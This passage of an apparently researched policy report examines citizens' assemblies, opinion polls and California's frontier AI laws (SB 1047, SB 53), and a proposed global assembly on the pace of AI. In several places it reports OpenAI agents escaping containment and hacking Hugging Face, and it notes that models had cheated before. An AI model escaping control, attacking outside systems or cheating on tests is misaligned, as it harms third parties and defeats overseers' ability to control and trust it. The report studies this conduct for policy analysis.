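Petit and Oleart found stronger signs of steering at a European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023. The organisers showed its 150 members a promotional video from the carmaker Renault, with no critic to answer it. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. But no similar panel heard different speakers, so nobody knows what these members would have recommended after a more critical introduction. The Swiss and Belgian cases also lack such a comparison. The evidence that speakers shape conclusions is plausible and consistent, but it comes from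 observation rather than experiment.

### What the authorities did

Belgium's panel got the warmest official reception. When the members presented their findings on 25 May 2024, the Prime Minister told them, "Now it is up to us to continue the work." Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, said their vision could inspire all levels of government. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* quotes both speeches, but neither contains a promise to adopt a particular measure.

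The government had hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which came out a month later. Any resemblance between the agenda and the panel's messages would be weak evidence of influence, because the messages were broad and often close to existing policy. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the companies that ran the panel, describes the messages as a general direction rather than specific measures for immediate use. The request about deepfakes was more specific but badly timed, because negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. The members had asked for follow-up, but no point-by-point official response appears to be on record.

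The panel also did little to inform other Belgians. The organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came. The members, who had called for a large effort to teach the public about AI, wrote that this lack of interest surprised them.

The Swiss government and parliament do not appear to have responded publicly to the 19 proposals either. EPFL and a private foundation paid for the assembly, and EPFL describes the results as a basis for further academic, institutional and political thinking. At least two members of parliament knew about the assembly, because they had spoken to it. Salathé hopes to repeat the exercise across the whole country.

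The AI Risk Inquiry had no official sponsor and addressed its recommendations to nobody in particular. Spencer invited people to use the document for lobbying, and no government response appears to be on record.

In Britain, representatives of Google, Mozilla, the trade body TechUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied to the People's Panel on the day it presented its recommendations. There appears to be no government reply on record. The panel had also asked for a continuing national conversation, with a role for itself. In spring 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, business, universities and the wider public met in Edinburgh to discuss AI policy. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the resulting report urged the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, so Britain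 evidently still did not have one two and a half years after the panel.

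## Polls and frontier AI law in California

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and another in 2025, which he signed. Pollsters asked the public about the first bill at least six times. Both bills dealt with frontier development, which most citizens in deliberative forums have barely discussed, so the case can show whether public opinion affects the companies that build the strongest models. Most respondents, though, received at most a paragraph of information about the subject from pollsters.

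### A veto and a narrower law

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024). The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan with tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

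The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could sue.

The American Prospect reports that SB 1047 passed the Assembly by an initial vote of 41 to 9, and that an earlier version passed the Senate by 32 to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence.

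Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, and Wiener used its recommendations to expand a new bill, Senate Bill 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, July 2025). Newsom signed this one in September 2025. It lets the largest developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices and report serious incidents, so that public bodies can check what the companies say. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way to gather evidence about AI's risks before settling on stricter rules.

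Wiener's bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them, the San Francisco Public Press reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Late amendments also narrowed its protections for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

Newsom approved SB 53 even though his main objection to the first bill seems to apply to it too. SB 53 also concentrates on the largest companies, and it defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The working group may have persuaded him that the threshold was acceptable, or he may have cared more about what the first bill would have required companies to do than about which companies it covered.

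### SB 53 in its first year

In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the incident that horrified many people in Engagious's focus groups. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener called the narrower law a mistake.

SB 1047 might have covered the incident. It would have required developers to report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A break-out followed by hacking seems to count as a model acting on its own. But OpenAI could have argued that it didn't increase the risk of a critical harm, since nobody died and the damage may have been far below $500 million.

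Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But officials open an investigation after they have heard of a problem, and incident reports are supposed to alert them to it. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues also recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its writers know the subject well, but they are no longer all outsiders, as one has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

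Politicians in Washington have tried to override state laws like this one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California continued to legislate, and Newsom had until 30 September 2026 to decide on more AI and privacy bills (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). By October, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

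### Three descriptions of one bill

Both sides of the fight over SB 1047 produced polls that favored their positions. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter regulation and says it exists to "both gauge and shape public opinion", surveyed 1,000 Californians in July 2024 (AIPI, 2024, *SB 1047 Survey*). In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted pollster Adam Rosenblatt's survey of 1,005 likely voters (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*).

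After critics attacked its polling, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center whom it calls an "anti-bill economist". They put the questions to 1,018 likely voters in September (AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

| | AIPI, July | AIPI with Ball, September | Rosenblatt, August |
|---|---|---|---|
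| What the bill does | Makes companies "conduct safety tests" | Requires "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" |
| Enforcement | Liability "if their models cause catastrophic harm" | The attorney general can "bring civil actions for violations" | Startups could pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for ignoring "state bureaucrats" |
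| Case for | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None |
| Case against | It will "needlessly create red tape" | It could cause "centralization of power within the AI industry" | "Burdensome regulations" could drive away investment and jobs |
| Support | 59% | 62% | 28% |
| Oppose | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Neither | 22% | 13% | 26% |

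Among people who took a side, 71 per cent backed the bill in September and 38 per cent in the Chamber's poll. Timing is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because AIPI found 65 per cent in favour in another poll in early August (AIPI's *Poll*). Different samples and the Chamber's "neutral" option may account for some of it. Only a survey experiment could measure the effect of wording exactly, but a difference this large must come mostly from what respondents read.

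The Chamber's description was also inaccurate. It warned of fines on "small startup companies", but a company that spends more than $100 million on training a single model is not small. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered as one of the points that people misrepresented. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question used language from the bill about financial penalties. Wiener said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The poll is reasonable evidence only that Californians would dislike the bill as the Chamber described it.

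AIPI's July question was fairer, but it presented the opponents as people who accused supporters of "fear mongering" and complained about red tape. When respondents had to choose between the two sides' arguments, only 16 per cent chose the opponents'. In September, after Ball had helped to write those arguments, 28 per cent did, yet support for the bill was no lower than in July. The September figure for support is the most believable of the three because that poll stated the objections properly. In that poll, 68 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans supported the bill.

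Some of that support was soft. After respondents to the September poll learned which well-known people and groups backed each side, the lead shrank to 48 per cent against 33. That question asked whom they agreed with rather than whether they supported the bill, so the two results are not strictly comparable. In July, 59 per cent supported the bill, but only 47 per cent said their representatives should vote for it, and 38 per cent were unsure. Some respondents may not have held an opinion formed from one paragraph firmly enough to act on it.

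The answers on who should regulate AI depended on the wording too. In the Chamber's poll, likely voters preferred federal policies to state ones by 51 per cent to 25. In the September poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 per cent thought only the federal government should act. Many people evidently prefer a national law but would accept a state one if there is none. Politicians could therefore quote the Chamber's poll to support overriding state laws, or the September poll to defend SB 53.

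### Hearing both sides first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to inform people before asking their opinion. For its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 US adults spent about 20 minutes on an online survey in July and August 2025. They read a briefing on AI and, for most of the proposals, rated how convincing they found a series of arguments for and against. Then they gave their own view. According to the summary, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), experts from each side of the debate had checked that the material was accurate and balanced.

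| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests before use | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Government audits of systems in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Telling the government, on request, how a system was trained | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| A treaty against autonomous weapons | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

Republicans were at least as supportive of the first three proposals as Democrats, despite a White House plan that recommended against regulation. Independents were less supportive, and 46 per cent of them had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 27 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats. This is weak evidence that hearing about AI raises support for controlling it, because people who follow the news less may also be warier of any new government power.

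These proposals relate to frontier AI only indirectly. The tests and audits would apply to systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, so like the Colorado AI Act they would barely affect frontier development. The briefing mentioned that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could escape human control and that others think this fear is exaggerated. It said such long-term concerns would be covered later, but respondents were never offered a policy on loss of control, and the closest option was the weapons treaty.

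Respondents gave their views on each proposal only after reading the arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Between 59 and 69 per cent found each argument against compulsory tests at least somewhat convincing. The highest figure was for the argument that the tests would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power". Because 79 per cent favoured the tests, at least 48 per cent of the sample (69 + 79 − 100) must have favoured them despite finding that argument at least somewhat convincing.

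A large majority can still support regulation even when most people find a complaint about bureaucrats persuasive, provided they also hear the case in favour. Respondents to the Chamber's poll heard only the case against it, which probably lowered support more than the word "bureaucrats" did.

The survey was also slanted. Each debate on a proposal opened with an argument in favour, and respondents then had to choose between "favor" and "oppose", with no option for the undecided. When they rated the testing proposal from 0 to 10, 70 per cent put it above the midpoint and 15 per cent called it "just tolerable", so some of the 79 per cent who favoured it were lukewarm. The Program could measure the effect of its arguments by asking a random half of the sample for their views before showing them the arguments.

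In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation ran a much larger series of surveys, with more than 40,000 people nationally and in competitive states and districts. *Common Ground in Colorado's Battleground District?* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally, across 14 topics that included AI. But the organisers chose the questions because they had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys. The series is therefore a good test of whether that agreement extends to competitive districts, but it is a poor measure of how often Americans agree. Respondents in one Colorado district estimated that only 32 per cent of federal politicians' decisions match what most Americans would choose.

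### Attention in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), though the Center isn't a neutral observer because its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Some company leaders were also calling for a slowdown that month, so the resignation was not the only prompt.

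*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults at the end of September. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too fast", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten people thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

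Majorities already favoured caution before the events of September, so those events may not explain these numbers. On 18 August, 72 per cent of 1,000 adults supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully (Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026)). In April, 57 per cent of registered voters wanted significant government regulation of AI and 9 per cent wanted minimal regulation (Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026)). The two polls' questions differ too much for their results to show a trend. To detect an effect of the resignation, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question before and after it.

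Just Capital, which researches how companies behave, also included a reason for a pause in its question and counted "slowing" together with "pausing", so some of the 72 per cent in favour may want only a little more testing. People who use AI every day were more likely to support a pause (78 per cent) and also more aware of the drawbacks: 46 per cent of them said that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem, compared with 33 per cent of all respondents.

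However, people who use AI do not necessarily understand it. Tully and colleagues found that people who scored lower on AI knowledge tests used it more. The daily users also trusted the industry more. When asked who should monitor AI safety, 47 per cent of them chose one of two bodies made up of industry leaders, compared with 29 per cent of all respondents. People who want companies to slow down can therefore still favour industry self-supervision.

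None of these polls tested what people knew, so they are not evidence that knowledge rose along with attention. Two small signs suggest that people still knew little over the summer. Most people in Engagious's groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, and 23 per cent of those who told Just Capital they supported a pause named no specific concern that it should address. Repeating Bryson Gillette's 16-question test, with an updated answer key, would show whether the public knew more after September than it had a year earlier.

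Voters also had little opportunity to act on their worry about AI in November's midterm elections. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), even though most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Few voters in Jain's June survey named AI among their most important issues.

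Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. A candidate who wins by opposing a data centre learns that her voters care about a local issue, perhaps their electricity bills, but much less about whether they want outside tests of frontier models.

The best reason to think politicians may pay attention to these views is that many primary voters hold them. Verasight checked its respondents against voter files and found that 71 per cent of primary voters wanted significant regulation. Primary voters choose the candidates, so a legislator in a safe seat has more reason to fear them than the general public. However, these voters may want regulation without making it a condition of their vote.

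### Opinion, lobbying and the governor

One interpretation of events in California is that public opinion moved the law. In this account, majorities wanted safety rules, legislators passed them by wide margins, and a governor who had vetoed one bill, SB 1047, felt obliged to sign another. Supporters of SB 1047 shared this view. In statements that Senator Scott Wiener published after the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said, "People want their leaders to take action."

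In the other reading, the sponsors, the industry and the governor settled the matter among themselves while public opinion stayed broadly favourable. The veto fits this reading much better. A fair poll had just found 62 per cent of likely voters in favour of SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it without mentioning public opinion in his message. Opinion was favourable before both the veto and the signature, so it cannot by itself explain why he made opposite decisions. The bill, however, had changed a great deal by the time he signed it.

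The lobbying over SB 1047 was intense. The American Prospect reports that eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, hired a lobbyist to seek a veto, and Y Combinator, which invests in startups, hired one with close ties to Newsom. The *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also asked for a veto. Powerful people, including Elon Musk, supported the bill, so the veto was not simply a victory of money over the public. But the bill's supporters were mostly organised groups too, and one of its co-sponsors had commissioned its own poll in May.

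Wiener's concessions reveal more than the votes do about whether legislators followed public opinion. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 70 per cent of Californians wanted developers of large models to be liable for catastrophic harm, and 9 per cent did not. Only 53 per cent supported a new state body to oversee developers. If legislators had been following opinion, they would have dropped the state body before liability. Yet Winshell says liability was among the provisions traded away in the second bill, and it was also one of those that companies had most reason to oppose.

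Public opinion may still have ruled out some outcomes. Newsom promised in his veto message to keep working on the problem, and doing nothing might have been awkward in a state where most voters wanted rules. This influence is hard to observe because it would show only in bills that nobody introduced. But Newsom's own belief that the state should not wait for a catastrophe would have led to the same promise.

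It would also explain why the public had so little say over the details. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2025) surveyed Californians for the Carnegie Endowment and found a great deal of anxiety about AI and uncertainty about its specific effects. The results came out in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. People who are anxious but unsure about specifics can tell legislators to act, but they can't tell them where to set the threshold for reporting an incident, as lobbyists can. OpenAI's obligation to report the Hugging Face hack turned out to depend on that threshold.

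Better public understanding could therefore make a difference here, but probably only if voters knew something about the law as well as AI. They would need to know that a model had escaped containment, that SB 53 did not require a report, and that legislators could change this. If legislators lower the threshold, it will be hard to say how much voters contributed, because Wiener already wanted a stronger law and can now cite the incident to argue for one.

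## The proposal for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

California can make rules for the developers within its reach, but it cannot assure them that rivals in China will slow down too. In September 2026, two campaigners for deliberative democracy proposed a way around this problem: Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments. This assembly would consider how fast frontier AI should advance, whereas most earlier assemblies and Deliberative Polls on AI took its development for granted.

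### Company leaders call for a slower pace

The proposal came eleven days after the heads of the largest AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company's systems. According to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

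In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had already signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In a passage that Tang read out in a speech, recorded in SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

Agreeing to admit evaluators does not commit the companies to training weaker models, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes putting the agreement into practice as the harder part. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. The companies also disagree about how careful to be. Austin reports that within weeks Altman was explaining how OpenAI differed from Anthropic on strict guardrails, and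 said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He was judging what risk is acceptable for people who had no say in the decision.

"Pace" can mean different speeds for different kinds of AI. In a Japanese television interview two days before the proposal appeared (SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026)), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang wanted translation to keep accelerating, and wanted the computing power for systems beyond human understanding to go to areas known to be safe. An assembly would therefore have to decide which systems to slow down and by how much.

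### Why the race might be a stag hunt

A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Landemore and Tang think this problem is easier to solve than it looks, because the race resembles a "stag hunt", a story that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, she gets a small but certain meal and the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, so she settles for a hare only when she expects someone else to leave. In AI, the stag is frontier development slow enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is the lead that one developer or country gains by racing on.

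The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better. A and B could be two companies or two governments.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by slowing down if it is sure that B will too, and by racing if it is sure that B will race. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B will slow down, slowing down is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to A on average and racing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, so A races. Slowing down becomes the better choice when A thinks the chance is above two thirds. Raising A's trust from 50 to 80 per cent would therefore make A slow down without anyone forcing it to.

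The argument depends heavily on the 3 in the table. If racing while the other side slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, A should race whatever B does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More trust does not solve it, because a rival who can be relied on to slow down is also easy to beat. Landemore and Tang reject this description of the AI race, arguing that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader.

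Whether a government agrees should depend on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose a lead is worth 6 if all goes well and −4 if it ends in disaster. With a 30 per cent chance of disaster, the lead is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3, and the race is a stag hunt. With a 10 per cent chance, it is worth 5, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that want the same things could therefore face different games because they disagree about the risk. A president who considers the concerns exaggerated probably believes he is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a more trustworthy China would not change his mind.

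Such a government would need to face a penalty for racing or believe the danger was greater. An example Tang gave the week before also suggests that pressure matters. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) argued that investors made companies replace the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer only once the Montreal Protocol had set a date. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Because it worked partly through pressure, it fits poorly with the later essay's claim that the way out of the race is assurance rather than coercion.

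### Verification and a witness

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Verification matters because a developer's word that it has slowed down is worth little unless somebody can check. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the report on the incident included an admission that models had cheated before. Tang notes that the problem came to light this time only because an outside company had been harmed.

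Checking also reduces the trust each side needs. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching B early if it races in secret. If they catch it, A can resume racing and get 2 instead of 0. With the payoffs in the table, A should then slow down if it thinks B is at least 29 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 67 per cent without inspectors. But inspectors who examine systems they know about may never find a hidden training run, so 80 per cent could be very optimistic.

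Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but these evaluators would reassure few people in Beijing. Landemore and Tang point out that the labs hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. An assembly chosen by lot is meant to provide the credibility this arrangement lacks. Its members would have no particular stake in a lab and would not be seeking re-election, and a properly run lottery is hard to pack with supporters.

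An assembly shares these virtues with a jury, but like a jury it has to rely on other people's evidence. Its members could not search for hidden data centres or examine a model's weights, so they would know only what the evaluators told them. If the Chinese government distrusts the evaluators, it has no reason to believe an assembly that depends on them. Members could credibly report other things, such as whether the evaluators answered hostile questions or whether the developers wrote their own limits. That would help, but much less than knowing that a rival has stopped.

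### Would Washington and Beijing believe it?

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by sending inspectors to each other's sites. Each government relied on inspectors it had trained and paid. A global assembly would require governments to rely on strangers and let them hear about systems that each government regards as vital to its security.

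Choosing the members would also be contentious. If the organisers drew 1,000 people in proportion to the world's population, about 170 would live in China and about 40 in the United States. American officials could object that the Chinese members were not free to contradict their government. If the two countries had equal numbers of members, each American would have about four times the representation of each Chinese person. An assembly without Chinese members would have no credibility in Beijing.

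Governments have already begun to build separate institutions. In July 2026 Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* warned that bodies created only in Washington and allied forums would serve their own members. That month China held a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai with representatives of dozens of countries. The US and Chinese governments can also talk directly, and Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, mentions a meeting between their presidents planned for late September. An assembly seems unlikely by itself to get them to agree on inspections, and they hardly need one as a witness if they can agree in private.

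The assembly could still be useful in a smaller role. In a stag hunt, where both sides have to move together, they may want to slow down but have no common plan. A published proposal from a body that neither side controls could give them one, even if neither treats it as an authority. The proposal could also help a leader who wants to slow down defend that decision at home.

Researchers could test part of the argument cheaply. They could show officials in several countries the same finding, that a foreign developer had kept to an agreed limit, and randomly attribute it to the developer, a government inspectorate or an assembly chosen by lot. If officials found the assembly no more believable than the inspectorate, that would seriously weaken the claim that an assembly is a special kind of witness. Testing ordinary citizens would be much less informative, because they do not decide whether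 their country races to develop AI.

### From chatbots to a global assembly

In August, Landemore had published a more detailed plan for involving the public, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She had argued for government by lot in 2023, with Tang and Andrew Sorota (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). In the August plan, she asks what AI should do for people, what it should never do and who should govern it. She would ideally hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one. But because there may not be time, the plan starts with something faster and has three tiers.

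| Tier | What people do | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation through chatbots | Answer questions that AI models put to them | Months | A short interim draft, with regional differences |
| Online deliberation | Talk to one another live, with AI facilitators | Slower | A richer text that corrects the draft |
| Assemblies and referendums | Deliberate locally and nationally, then send the results to a global assembly | Years | A text that ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

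The order makes sense if nobody knows how much time is left, because even a process that stops early will have produced a text. The chatbot tier is technically possible. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Companies had run smaller consultations since 2022, but these dealt with how products should behave and left the pace of development to the companies.

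Landemore acknowledges that people who use chatbots do not represent humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. If such models summarised the world's answers, they could remove much of the disagreement. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record for people to check, but a few companies would still control all the models.

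Landemore's plan also fits poorly with the independence promised in the September essay. It begins by using the developers' own products and ends with a final assembly convened by the United Nations, an organisation of governments. Landemore sees the UN as a guarantee that the companies will not own the result. But later assemblies would start from a text drafted by the companies' models, and people who amend a draft tend to leave most of it unchanged. A Chinese official could reasonably regard the result as an American document, even if people from other countries had endorsed it.

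### How much force would it have?

Landemore does not expect the resulting constitution to be enforceable in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though many countries violate it daily. The comparison is fair about the influence such a document can have, but the Declaration's history is discouraging because a limit on the pace of AI would have to work within months. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law did not take effect until 1976.

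She also wants to penalise refusal, for example by excluding countries from joint safety research or from favourable arrangements for buying chips. The stag-hunt argument lacks such a penalty. If racing ahead is worth 5 and exclusion takes away 2, the payoff falls to 3 and slowing down together becomes the better choice again. But US companies design most of the leading AI chips, so it would be difficult to punish the United States by withholding them. The penalty would work best on countries that were already unlikely to win the race.

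An assembly also disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and recommends paying more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unlike a trade union or a political party, a disbanded group of forty strangers cannot punish a minister who ignores it several years later. The official silence that followed most earlier AI assemblies suggests that ministers know this. An assembly on pace would probably need unions, parties or similar organisations to take up its recommendations.

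### Can a diverse group judge better than experts?

Landemore's confidence in ordinary people rests on a theory from her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a large and varied group can often make better decisions than a small group of able people, because its members notice different things and their mistakes partly cancel out. Deliberation brings out information and arguments, and voting or averaging then combines the members' judgements.

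A result about averages shows how this can happen. The squared error of a group's average answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers, which measures how much they differ. Suppose an AI system will pass a certain test in 12 months, and three citizens guess 4, 10 and 19. Their squared errors are 64, 4 and 49, an average of 39. The variance of their guesses is 38. Their average guess is 11 months, so the group's squared error is 39 − 38 = 1. Three experts who all say 15 months each have a squared error of 9, which is better than the citizens' average of 39. But the experts' answers do not differ, so their group's squared error is also 9, compared with 1 for the citizens.

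The mistakes have to differ, though. If all three citizens had attended the same lesson on AI's rapid progress and guessed 4, 5 and 6 months, their average would be 5 and the squared error 49. AI forecasters have often made the same mistakes. Experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated progress in the 2022 tournament, and the public has recently forecast even slower progress in software. Members from many countries would bring varied experience of how AI affects jobs and public services, but perhaps not very varied views on how fast frontier models improve, because most would learn about that from the same few speakers.

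Landemore also draws on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group of diverse problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones under certain conditions. Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does not support the broad social conclusions people draw from it. In the theorem, all the problem-solvers can recognise a better answer when someone finds it, but people who disagree about the chance of losing control of AI cannot check the answer in this way.

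The case for rule by experts starts from the same difficulty. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent political decisions, and that giving more power to the knowledgeable might produce better ones. A mistake about frontier AI could harm everyone, including people who had no part in the decision. Someone who would not let a randomly selected group approve a nuclear reactor's design has some reason to object to one approving an AI system.

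But AI experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, unlike reactor designers, who mostly agree about how reactors fail. Someone would have to choose which AI experts get to decide, and many of those who know most work for companies that profit from AI. Knowing about a risk also does not give experts the right to decide how much of it others must bear. A patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon may know the chance of dying far better.

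### Which decisions to give an assembly

One way to combine the two is to divide the work. In the August essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks. Xiyue considers assemblies well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. They should not choose the response in an emergency, but they can set limits on emergency action in advance.

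Suppose an assembly had decided that officials may disconnect a model for up to 72 hours if it attacks outside computers, and must then publish their reasons. During an attack, engineers would work out what had happened and officials could disconnect the model within the hour, without anyone having to explain computer security to a hundred assembly members first. The assembly would meet months later to judge whether the officials had respected the limits.

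This answers much of the objection about emergencies, but slow rule changes are still a problem. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* suggests that deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and take safety into account. That holds only if developers wait for the result. Organisers can easily spend months recruiting members and preparing materials, long enough for a test such as ARC-AGI-3 to go from nearly impossible for AI to mostly solved. An assembly might not publish its limits for one generation of models until the next has arrived, so it would need to meet again regularly or write rules that do not depend on particular tests.

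Briefings create a different problem, because whoever explains the technology can influence what members want done about it. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that 100 Americans spend three months learning about AI before choosing among constitutions for AI models. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and frontier labs would supply some of the constitutions. Even perfectly representative members could be left to choose only among options that suited the labs.

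Observers suspected speakers of steering the Belgian panel too, but had no comparison group to prove it. The organisers of a global assembly could create one by dividing the members at random into two halves, having a different rival team brief each half, and comparing the halves' votes before bringing them together. A sharp difference between the votes would show how much the choice of briefing team had mattered.

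### Where facts and values mix

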